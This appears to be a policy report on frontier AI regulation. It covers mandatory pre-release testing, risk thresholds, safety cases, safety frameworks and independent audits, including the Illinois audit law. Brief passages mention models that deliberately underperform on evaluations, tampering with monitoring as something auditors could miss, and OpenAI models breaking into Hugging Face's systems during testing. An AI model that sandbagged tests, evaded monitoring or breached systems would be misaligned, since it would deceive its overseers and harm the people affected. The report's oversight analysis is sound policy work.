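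Tests are good at showing that some dangers exist but much worse at showing that a model is safe. This supports a law that requires tests in order to find problems, but not one that treats a passed test as a certificate of safety. Both papers warn that too much trust in evaluations could lead to risky releases.

### Whether companies would test enough without a law

Testing takes time, and a competitor may use that time to release first. The delay hurts only the developer, while a pandemic or a large cyberattack would mostly harm people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore test less than the public would want.

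The ASPIRE paper supports this with cases from other industries. Tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Boeing rushed the certification of the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor's deliveries, and the rush contributed to two fatal crashes. These cases show that commercial pressure can lead companies to disregard dangers they know about, even in an industry with compulsory safety checks, but they do not show how AI companies behave.

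Frontier developers already do a good deal of testing voluntarily. OpenAI says it has worked for more than a year with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute, on its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also says that working with the two bodies has helped it fix security flaws quickly. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let both bodies test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft's agreement with the UK institute also covers new test methods and research on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations, according to the institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

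These voluntary agreements weaken the claim that companies will skip outside testing altogether unless the law requires it. There is still a case for a law, because a developer can leave an agreement when a test threatens an important release, and a developer that never joins faces no penalty. The developers that most need outside testing may be the least willing to accept it. Companies that already test thoroughly also have a commercial reason to want a mandate, because it would impose the same delays on their rivals.

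### Whether results would change decisions

A test can reveal a danger without preventing it. The ASPIRE paper acknowledges that outside testing matters only if it changes important decisions, and that this may require regulators and the public to have more influence over developers.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes a federal law requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and then recommend changes. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

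Khan (2026), who analyzes the plan in detail for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this makes the "mandatory" test closer to advice. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits would still restrain a developer. That may be enough for moderate risks, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe doesn't undo it. Khan also points out that the deadline would make the rule weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests extending it for a limited time instead of letting the release go ahead automatically.

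OpenAI's plan would have more influence than this criticism implies. A company that released a model against published official advice would have trouble defending itself in court if the predicted harm occurred. The plan would also ban unevaluated frontier systems from federal agencies' computers, so a developer that refused the test would lose its government customers. But the ban would cover only systems that had not had a recognised evaluation, so a developer with a bad result could still sell to the government unless Congress also required a pass.

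An evaluation can guide decisions without giving the regulator a veto over release if the law specifies what must happen after a given result. The law might require the developer to fix a weakness and repeat the test, or to offer the model only to identified customers until it has done both. The power to refuse a release altogether is a form of licensing and needs a separate justification.

### Evaluation duties in current law

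The EU imposes the clearest legal duty to evaluate models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. In some circumstances, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

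Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to test for each systemic risk with methods strong enough to match the attackers they are worried about, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. They must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, they must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

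These commitments cover most of the ASPIRE conditions, but the developer still chooses its evaluators. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and find none could also become a large loophole while qualified evaluators are scarce. Regulators could narrow this loophole by keeping a list of evaluators and their availability, so that a developer could not easily claim to have found none.

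American law leaves more decisions about evaluation to the developer. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the summary it publishes with each new frontier model must include the extent to which third parties were involved. The law does not require a particular test, a minimum testing period or an independent tester.

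At the federal level, testing remains voluntary. The White House's June 2026 executive order focuses on voluntary checks before release, according to Khan. All three main proposals in Congress would set up evaluations, according to Transformer's December survey.

### Mandatory tests and who should pay for them

Microsoft and OpenAI now both want a law that makes US government testing of the most capable models compulsory before release. They differ on how soon the requirement should start and how much force it should have.

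Microsoft proposes three layers of evaluation: thorough testing by the developer, assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most serious risks. Governments would test models that advance the frontier, because those models may have new abilities and officials have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 8 December that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that the plan would also let officials halt releases by mid-2027.

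OpenAI's June plan would make the test mandatory only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. In September the company asked Congress for mandatory rules that included independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI repeated its call for stronger public testing bodies in the second part of its plan.

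Waiting for CAISI to be ready is reasonable, since a poor test could give false reassurance. But Congress could postpone the duty indefinitely by underfunding the agency. A fixed starting date and enough money to meet it would prevent this. Quartz reported that Anthropic made a stricter proposal in June that would let the government block or delay dangerous releases. It would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

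Microsoft wants governments to invest in the science, staff and secure facilities that testing requires. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI and let it give grants to new assessment organisations, while developers would hire their own auditors each year. The ASPIRE paper puts more of the cost on developers, who would give outside testers enough money and computing power. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan does not specify who pays for compliance, and that the cost could deter a start-up about to cross the threshold.

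Khan also questions whether the US needs a new industry of private testers. Governments use private assessors when they have too many products to examine themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner, would not depend on the companies for their fees, and could work more easily with classified information. However, the number of models and versions may grow, and OpenAI argues that several groups of experts will find more than a single gatekeeper would. A government agency would also have to recruit people from the companies it tests, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest. It would need final control over the test methods, because developers who write the tests largely decide what counts as dangerous.

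Khan reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. The main difficulties are hiring scarce experts and building classified computing facilities, because running tests takes far less computing than training a model. If five developers split the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is trivial for the largest companies but 4 percent of revenue for one that takes in $500 million. A charge based on revenue would therefore be fairer. New York already makes developers pay for its register. If an agency collected a similar charge and chose the testers itself, developers could pay for the tests without controlling who examines their models.

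## Safety frameworks, risk thresholds and safety cases

Test results show some of what a model can do, but someone still has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. A law can use three tools to make the developer justify that decision. It can require the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a set of rules for all its frontier models. It can set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and require the developer to keep each model below it. Or it can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use.

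A developer can follow its safety framework exactly without estimating how many people its model might harm. A risk threshold requires that estimate. A safety case goes further by requiring the developer to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion, so that a reviewer can look for flaws in the reasoning. But each safety case covers one system, and only a framework publicly commits the developer to how it will treat future systems.

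### Broad principles or precise rules

All three tools leave the developer some choice of method, and lawmakers have to decide how much. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two styles of regulation. A rule requires or forbids a specific act, such as driving faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and drivers work out what that means. For frontier AI, a rule might require developers to test every model with a particular protocol, while a principle might only require models to be safe and secure.

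With a rule, a company knows in advance what it has to do, and an official can easily check whether it did. But rules go out of date, and a company can obey them all while ignoring a danger they don't cover. Principles last longer and reward companies for inventing better safeguards. But they take more work to enforce, because officials have to judge each case, and two officials may judge the same conduct differently.

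Most requirements fall somewhere between the two extremes, and lawmakers can choose a different point for each. Schuett and colleagues propose four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be at most:

- How well do experts understand the risk?
- Do they know which actions would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' interests match the public's?

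Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details also depends on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives fit the requirement's purpose, and whether the higher bodies can supervise the lower ones.

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper and conclude that most requirements should stay fairly abstract for now. For example, the best way to bring out a model's full abilities differs between models, and the developer's own staff usually know most about it. A detailed testing rule could quickly become obsolete. Lawmakers can already specify some things precisely, such as the categories of information that developers must report.

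The paper therefore recommends starting with principles under close supervision. Regulators would need investigative powers and might station officials permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently hire experts, and the requirements would become more rule-like as good practice emerged. American nuclear regulation instead began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and seemed too burdensome. But AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, whereas nuclear regulators knew more at first because the military had developed the technology.

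Principles favour companies that can out-argue the regulator. The outcome of a dispute over whether precautions were "adequate" depends partly on expertise, and a large developer can bring more engineers and lawyers to it than a new agency can. A smaller company with the same safeguards might lose the same argument.

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second assumption is plausible when officials can check a claim themselves, for instance by repeating a test, but much less so when the claim rests on the developer's private knowledge of its own model. The lack of expertise that makes precise rules unwise also weakens the supervision that principles depend on, so a government that adopts principles but postpones hiring experts would have imprecise rules and weak supervision.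 Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help, because a dispute that nobody could settle would then count against release. Publishing the reasons for each decision would also help, because outsiders could see whether large companies got easier treatment.

### Putting a number on acceptable harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, draws on industries that already set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this, and an operator whose risk falls between them has to keep reducing it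 until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

An AI developer could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk and adding safeguards or holding the model back if the estimate is too high. It could also use the threshold indirectly, to set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The developer would map the ways a model could lead to harm, work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed the risk threshold, and then test for that level of ability.

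The GovAI paper recommends relying mainly on the indirect method at first, because tests of capability are much more reliable than estimates of harm. Harm is hard to estimate because there have been few AI disasters to learn from, and because developers know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about terrorists and society's weak points. Until the estimates improve, the paper recommends using them to inform a release decision but not to settle it. An estimate above the limit might oblige the developer to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests.

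An invented example shows how fragile the estimates are. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of success. A new model would raise that chance to 0.03 percent. The model then adds

50 × (0.0003 − 0.0001) = 0.01 expected attacks a year,

or one a century. If the limit is 0.001 a year, the model exceeds it tenfold. But nobody can count would-be attackers accurately, and the model's effect on their chances is also largely a matter of judgement. The table shows what happens if these inputs are wrong by a factor of ten.

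| Assumption | Expected attacks added per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts, chance rises by 0.02 percentage points | 0.01 | 10 times the limit |
| 5 attempts, same rise | 0.001 | At the limit |
| 500 attempts, same rise | 0.1 | 100 times the limit |
| 5 attempts, rise of 0.002 points | 0.0001 | A tenth of the limit |
| 500 attempts, rise of 0.2 points | 1 | 1,000 times the limit |

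With one uncertain input, the model's risk could be anywhere from just acceptable to a hundred times too high. With two such inputs, the highest estimate is ten thousand times the lowest. A developer that wants to release the model has a strong incentive to choose a low estimate, and could defend it without making an arithmetic error. The GovAI paper suggests that regulators check the estimates or that companies bring in outside assessors. A company could also ask different people to estimate each stage of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen or releasing it, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the total.

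The indirect method does not remove this uncertainty. In the invented example, a limit of 0.001 allows a model to raise each group's chance of success by only 0.002 percentage points. Experts would have to judge how skilled a model must be to have that effect, and they could easily be wrong. But they would make the judgement before anyone knew how the new model had scored, and outsiders would have time to challenge it, so it would be much harder to manipulate than a judgement made in the week before a launch.

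A risk threshold also needs a baseline. If a competitor's model has already raised the attackers' chance of success to 0.025 percent, the new model adds only 0.0025 expected attacks a year instead of 0.01. The GovAI paper warns that each company could then use other companies' recklessness to justify its own. Limits for single models can also miss the combined risk. Five models that each add 0.0008 expected attacks a year would all pass, although together they would add four times the limit. A regulator could address the baseline problem by measuring every model against the same fixed baseline, and the combined risk by setting a limit for the industry as a whole.

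Other industries have no agreed risk threshold that AI regulators could copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly likelihood of anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Setting a threshold for AI means weighing possible deaths against scientific and economic benefits, and deciding how cautious to be when both are uncertain. Companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make them, and this seems right even while the estimates are poor, because a legislature can decide how much risk the public should bear even if nobody can measure that risk precisely.

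### Safety cases in nuclear power and aviation

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once demonstrated safety mainly by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies too little reason to examine their systems as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases emerged as the alternative. The company has to argue that its system is safe enough, and reviewers assume it isn't until the argument convinces them. In nuclear power, a regulator may have to approve a company's safety case before licensing it to build or operate a plant. Safety cases are also common in aviation, and makers of self-driving cars have adopted them more recently.

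In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Buhl and colleagues cite the review as a warning about confirmation bias and conclude that a capable reviewer is essential. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

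A safety case has four parts. The scope describes the system, who will have access to it, and which changes would require a new case. The objective is the main claim, for example that the risk is below a certain threshold. The arguments break this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and the evidence supports each smaller claim. A developer can build a case around its safety framework, but it must show that it followed the framework and explain why doing so makes the model safe enough.

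A developer can argue that its model could not cause serious harm even if it tried (an inability argument), or that safeguards would stop it (a control argument). The developer might also argue that the model can be trusted not to misuse its abilities, or that other AI systems have reliably checked it. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, also from 2024, develops an inability argument for cyberattacks in more detail.

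### A short safety case and its weakest step

Here is a short inability case for an imaginary model, using the same invented figures of 50 attempts a year and a 0.01 percent chance of success.

1. **Scope.** The developer keeps the model on its own servers. The case lasts twelve months, or until new tools or training improve the model by more than a stated margin.
2. **Main claim.** Releasing the model adds no more than 0.001 expected biological attacks a year.
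3. **Where the model could help.** Practical laboratory work is the only stage of an attack at which the model could make much difference. The evidence is a study of possible attacks by biosecurity experts.
4. **What the model can do.** The model does not help untrained people with this work. In a trial, 40 volunteers used the model and 40 did not, and nobody in either group completed the task.
5. **Later improvement.** The model will not gain the ability within a year. Testers gave it extra training and better tools, and it still failed.

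The fourth step is the weakest. If none of 40 people succeed, the true success rate could still be about 7 percent. If someone who completes the laboratory work has a 1 percent chance of carrying out the rest of the attack, the whole attack could succeed 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent without the model. With 50 attempts a year, the model could add an expected 0.03 successful attacks a year, thirty times what the main claim allows.

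A larger trial would not fix the argument. In this example, a baseline of 0.01 percent means that unaided attackers complete the laboratory work 1 percent of the time. The model could raise that figure only to 1.2 percent without exceeding the limit, and a trial would need tens of thousands of volunteers to detect so small a difference. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model fails at much easier tasks. It could also switch to a control argument and check the identity of anyone who asks detailed questions about pathogens. A critic would then ask how easily an attacker could fool the check.

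Other figures raise the same difficulty. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case limits the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year, though they stress that this is only an illustration. Aircraft engineers can support very small probability estimates by combining the measured failure rates of many parts, but nobody has comparable data for an AI model. A safety case can still be useful, because writing the argument down exposes the gap between the trial's results and the conclusion, which a favourable test score alone would hide.

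### Whether regulators should rely on safety cases

Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit the AI industry better than detailed rules as a way to decide whether a release poses unacceptable risk, because the technology changes quickly, developers have most of the expertise, and only a few wealthy companies would bear the cost. They also warn that review is subjective, so a poor case may pass and officials have more room to do favours. They add that regulators may remain dependent on the industry's account of good practice if they never have to work it out themselves.

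One remedy is to have an independent group write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The regulator would then read the best arguments on both sides. This partly addresses the worry that developers will out-argue regulators, because officials would no longer have to find every flaw themselves. It would work only if the group had access to the model and did not depend on the developer for income.

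Regulators could start by collecting safety cases only for information, without the power to refuse a release, and gain experience before relying on them. Belfield would require a risk assessment before each training run. This assessment could also be a safety case, although it would have to rely largely on forecasts.

Safety cases are likely to become harder to write as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected the first ones to use inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and expected these arguments to fail once models gained such abilities. Inability arguments have already failed for some models in cybersecurity. OpenAI could hardly argue that its models are incapable of serious attacks after they broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Developers must now rely more on control arguments, whose methods are less mature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*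 (2026) adds that safety cases about AI alignment borrow their name and rationale from safety-critical industries but differ significantly from established practice there. The record of safety cases in nuclear power is therefore weak evidence for how well these newer ones will work.

Buhl and colleagues reply that the lack of good methods is no reason to delay requiring safety cases. If nobody can write a convincing case for a very dangerous system, the developer should not deploy it. This position is reasonable for a regulator that can stop a release, but less persuasive where the regulator can only read the case.

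### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Twelve developers had published safety policies when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, combines elements of all three tools.

Google DeepMind's framework is organised around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. They cover areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Version 3.0 described the company's risk assessments in more detail, including explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas, so that Google can start to respond before a model reaches a critical level.

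The company also raised its standard for protecting models from theft to "level 2+" for three types of dangerous capability, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous*. Google's levels broadly follow the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND, on which only level 3 or higher is likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The new standard is an improvement, but it is therefore probably not enough to protect a model from a foreign government that badly wants it.

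ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, says that Google may not deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has approved a documented safety case. Google thus writes the capability levels, prepares the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. A review of the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the tracked levels and the stricter security, but calls the section on governance thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

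It therefore matters where the reviewers sit within the company. According to a Russian news report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), about 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models were due to move in September 2026 from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, but it also puts them in the division that defends the company to regulators, where reporting bad news is awkward.

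On 30 September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public and gave only restricted access (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Restricting access makes a safety case easier to write, because the developer has to show only that the model is safe when used by a limited group. The developer can then collect evidence from that use before making the harder case for a general release.

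### What the laws require a framework to contain

California and the EU both make developers write down their approach to risk. California's SB 53 requires them to publish this framework. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice send the full version to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | Risk tiers and the reasons for them, including at least one tier the model has not reached |
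| Safeguards | How it applies them and reviews whether they are adequate before release or extensive internal use | Which safeguards each tier would require |
| Forecasts | Not required | When the developer expects its models to reach higher tiers |
| Outsiders | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whether and how outside views, including those of governments, affect its decisions |
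| Responsibility | Internal governance that ensures the developer carries out the framework | Who in the company is responsible for managing risk |
| Changes | Yearly review; publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Yearly assessment; updates to the AI Office within five business days |

A Californian framework must also cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents and handles the risks of internal use. The EU code deals with security and incidents mainly in separate commitments.

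Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a numerical limit on risk. The code comes closer to a risk threshold, because developers must define what level of risk they consider acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. It also comes closer to requiring a safety case, because the developer's report on each model must include a detailed justification for that judgment and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. SB 53 relies mainly on the framework itself.

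This reliance follows from what Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify", in which the state trusts companies to design their own methods and then checks their claims about those methods. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, SB 53 is a set of principles that each developer turns into rules for itself. Those rules are binding, since a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty.

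The drawback is that companies have good reason to promise as little as possible. A developer that pledges to run a particular test by a particular date can be fined for missing it, but a pledge to "consider appropriate safeguards" is hard to break. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues says California still has to work out how detailed frameworks should be.

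Companies can make more precise promises. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the results of bounties for its biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged its own success, but because it had named a standard and a date, an outside auditor would have something definite to check. California could require every framework to name standards and dates without dictating which safeguards a company uses.

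## Independent audits and compliance reviews

An audit is an independent check of a developer's conduct, records or claims against a stated standard. When Anthropic met its target for testing its weapons filters, it made that judgement itself, whereas in an audit an outsider would make it. Audits also differ from evaluations. An evaluation might find that a model can plan a cyberattack, while an audit might find that the developer ran the tests it had promised, reported the results accurately and followed its own rules when deciding to release the model. Auditors sometimes test models too, but they do so to check the developer's claims.

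A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough to control the risks. A company that promises very little could easily pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review.

Some companies have internal auditors, who work separately from the product teams. They know the company well and can fix problems cheaply before outsiders arrive. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does not treat internal auditors as independent enough to reassure the public.

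### How a compliance review would work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), a paper led by GovAI, gives practical guidance for companies that volunteer for an outside review. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission one. The paper cites research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. Reviews could also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because some developers base the level of risk they accept partly on what their competitors have released.

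No single type of firm has all the skills a compliance review needs. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run such reviews and protect secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but have never done a compliance review. Consultants, security auditors, law firms and specialised AI audit firms also lack some of the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour using more than one type of firm, such as an accounting firm that hires an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor.

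Reviewers can draw on four tiers of evidence. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to manage safety. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and process documents, shows how it turns those intentions into routines. Interviews and internal messages provide operational evidence of what staff do in practice, and system logs and test results provide technical evidence. Reviewers who see more can reach firmer conclusions but can also leak more. One study found 247 security incidents that third parties had caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and requiring them to read sensitive documents on site.

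Reviewers also need a way to turn a broad promise into something they can check. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a model's safety case will remain accurate after release. A reviewer could grade that promise as kept or broken, which takes little work but is subjective. Alternatively, the company could divide the promise into controls, which are specific measures such as naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer would then test a random sample of the controls. This makes the result less subjective, but a company that writes its own controls can choose easy ones. A reviewer could also grade each process on a five-level maturity scale, though Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

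The paper combines these choices into three versions of a review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises directly | A simple set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
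| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What customers, industry bodies and governments learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| Response to failures | No delay to any activity | Delay some activities, such as a release, until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

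The minimalist version might help a company practise, but it would give outsiders almost no assurance. The reviewer would mainly see what managers intended, and the company could announce the review without saying whether it had passed. The more ambitious version is much better because it includes interviews and a published result. Employees may still hold back because they fear retaliation or breaking confidentiality agreements, so reviewers need to interview them in private. Staff may also behave unusually well around the date of an annual review. Homewood and colleagues point out that this would be useful if a planned release triggered the review, since staff would then be most careful around the release, when care matters most.

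### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger kind of audit, which would check a company's safety and security claims, assess its practices against relevant standards, and cover the whole company. Several co-authors are from GovAI, and others work for organisations that could carry out such audits.

Advocates of company-wide audits argue that a correct finding about one product can be misleading. A company's public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal model with wider permissions has few. The company may also protect its API well but leave the servers that hold the weights exposed. A correct finding can also become outdated within days if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

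The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
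| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, decision records, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, including their internal workings, and any company decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Also the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

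Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026. They suggest that level 4 audits might eventually help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

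Stating an audit's level would help prevent a misunderstanding common in finance, where the public often thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about ten years. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. For several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without confirming the balances directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Brundage and colleagues cite the case as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients, but Wirecard was a small part of EY's business. The case is better evidence that even a large, financially secure auditor can fail if it trusts the client's documents. A level 1 audit of an AI company has the same weakness, because the auditor largely takes the company's word.

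### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York did consider one, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that the bills then pending there and in Illinois included annual third-party audits.

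The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

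The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the audit covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks. This section also includes the reports that developers publish with new models and the summaries of internal use that they send to the state. The audit does not cover the separate sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit is largely a compulsory compliance review. The auditor can criticise weak internal controls but does not have to say whether the framework is adequate.

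The law does not specify a level of assurance or a deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well after January 2028. A developer that skips an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about the estimated price of a level 2 audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a large company, bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

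A developer may be able to follow a federal law instead, but only if Illinois finds that the federal law requires equivalent audits. No federal law does yet. Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of certain online platforms and search engines. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of the same trend. The EU AI Act has no equivalent annual audit for frontier developers. A 2025 draft of its Code of Practice recommended that companies assess whether they would follow their frameworks, but allowed them to do the assessment themselves.

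### Audits without an agreed standard

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these were written mainly for auditing company accounts. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Most existing laws also don't specify how good a developer's safety policies must be. Two competent auditors could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

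Vague frameworks make compliance harder to audit. As an example, Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making certain final decisions. No auditor could find that the company had breached this. Homewood and colleagues suggest specifying when the company would have to consult an expert.

A compulsory audit gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague. Reviewers could counter this by listing the commitments that are too vague to check, as Homewood and colleagues propose. Publishing the list would give companies some reason to be specific. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. Auditors could then judge adequacy as well as compliance, although they would have to rely on the same uncertain risk estimates as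 everyone else.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who will usually want to be hired again next year. Homewood and colleagues warn that the pressure to please the developer may be strongest for small audit firms, because one large client can provide much of their income.

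Financial regulators often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A specialist auditor whose income came equally from five frontier developers would get 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other clients. An auditor that sold consulting to a developer it audits would create a new conflict, and it is unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests covers such contracts.

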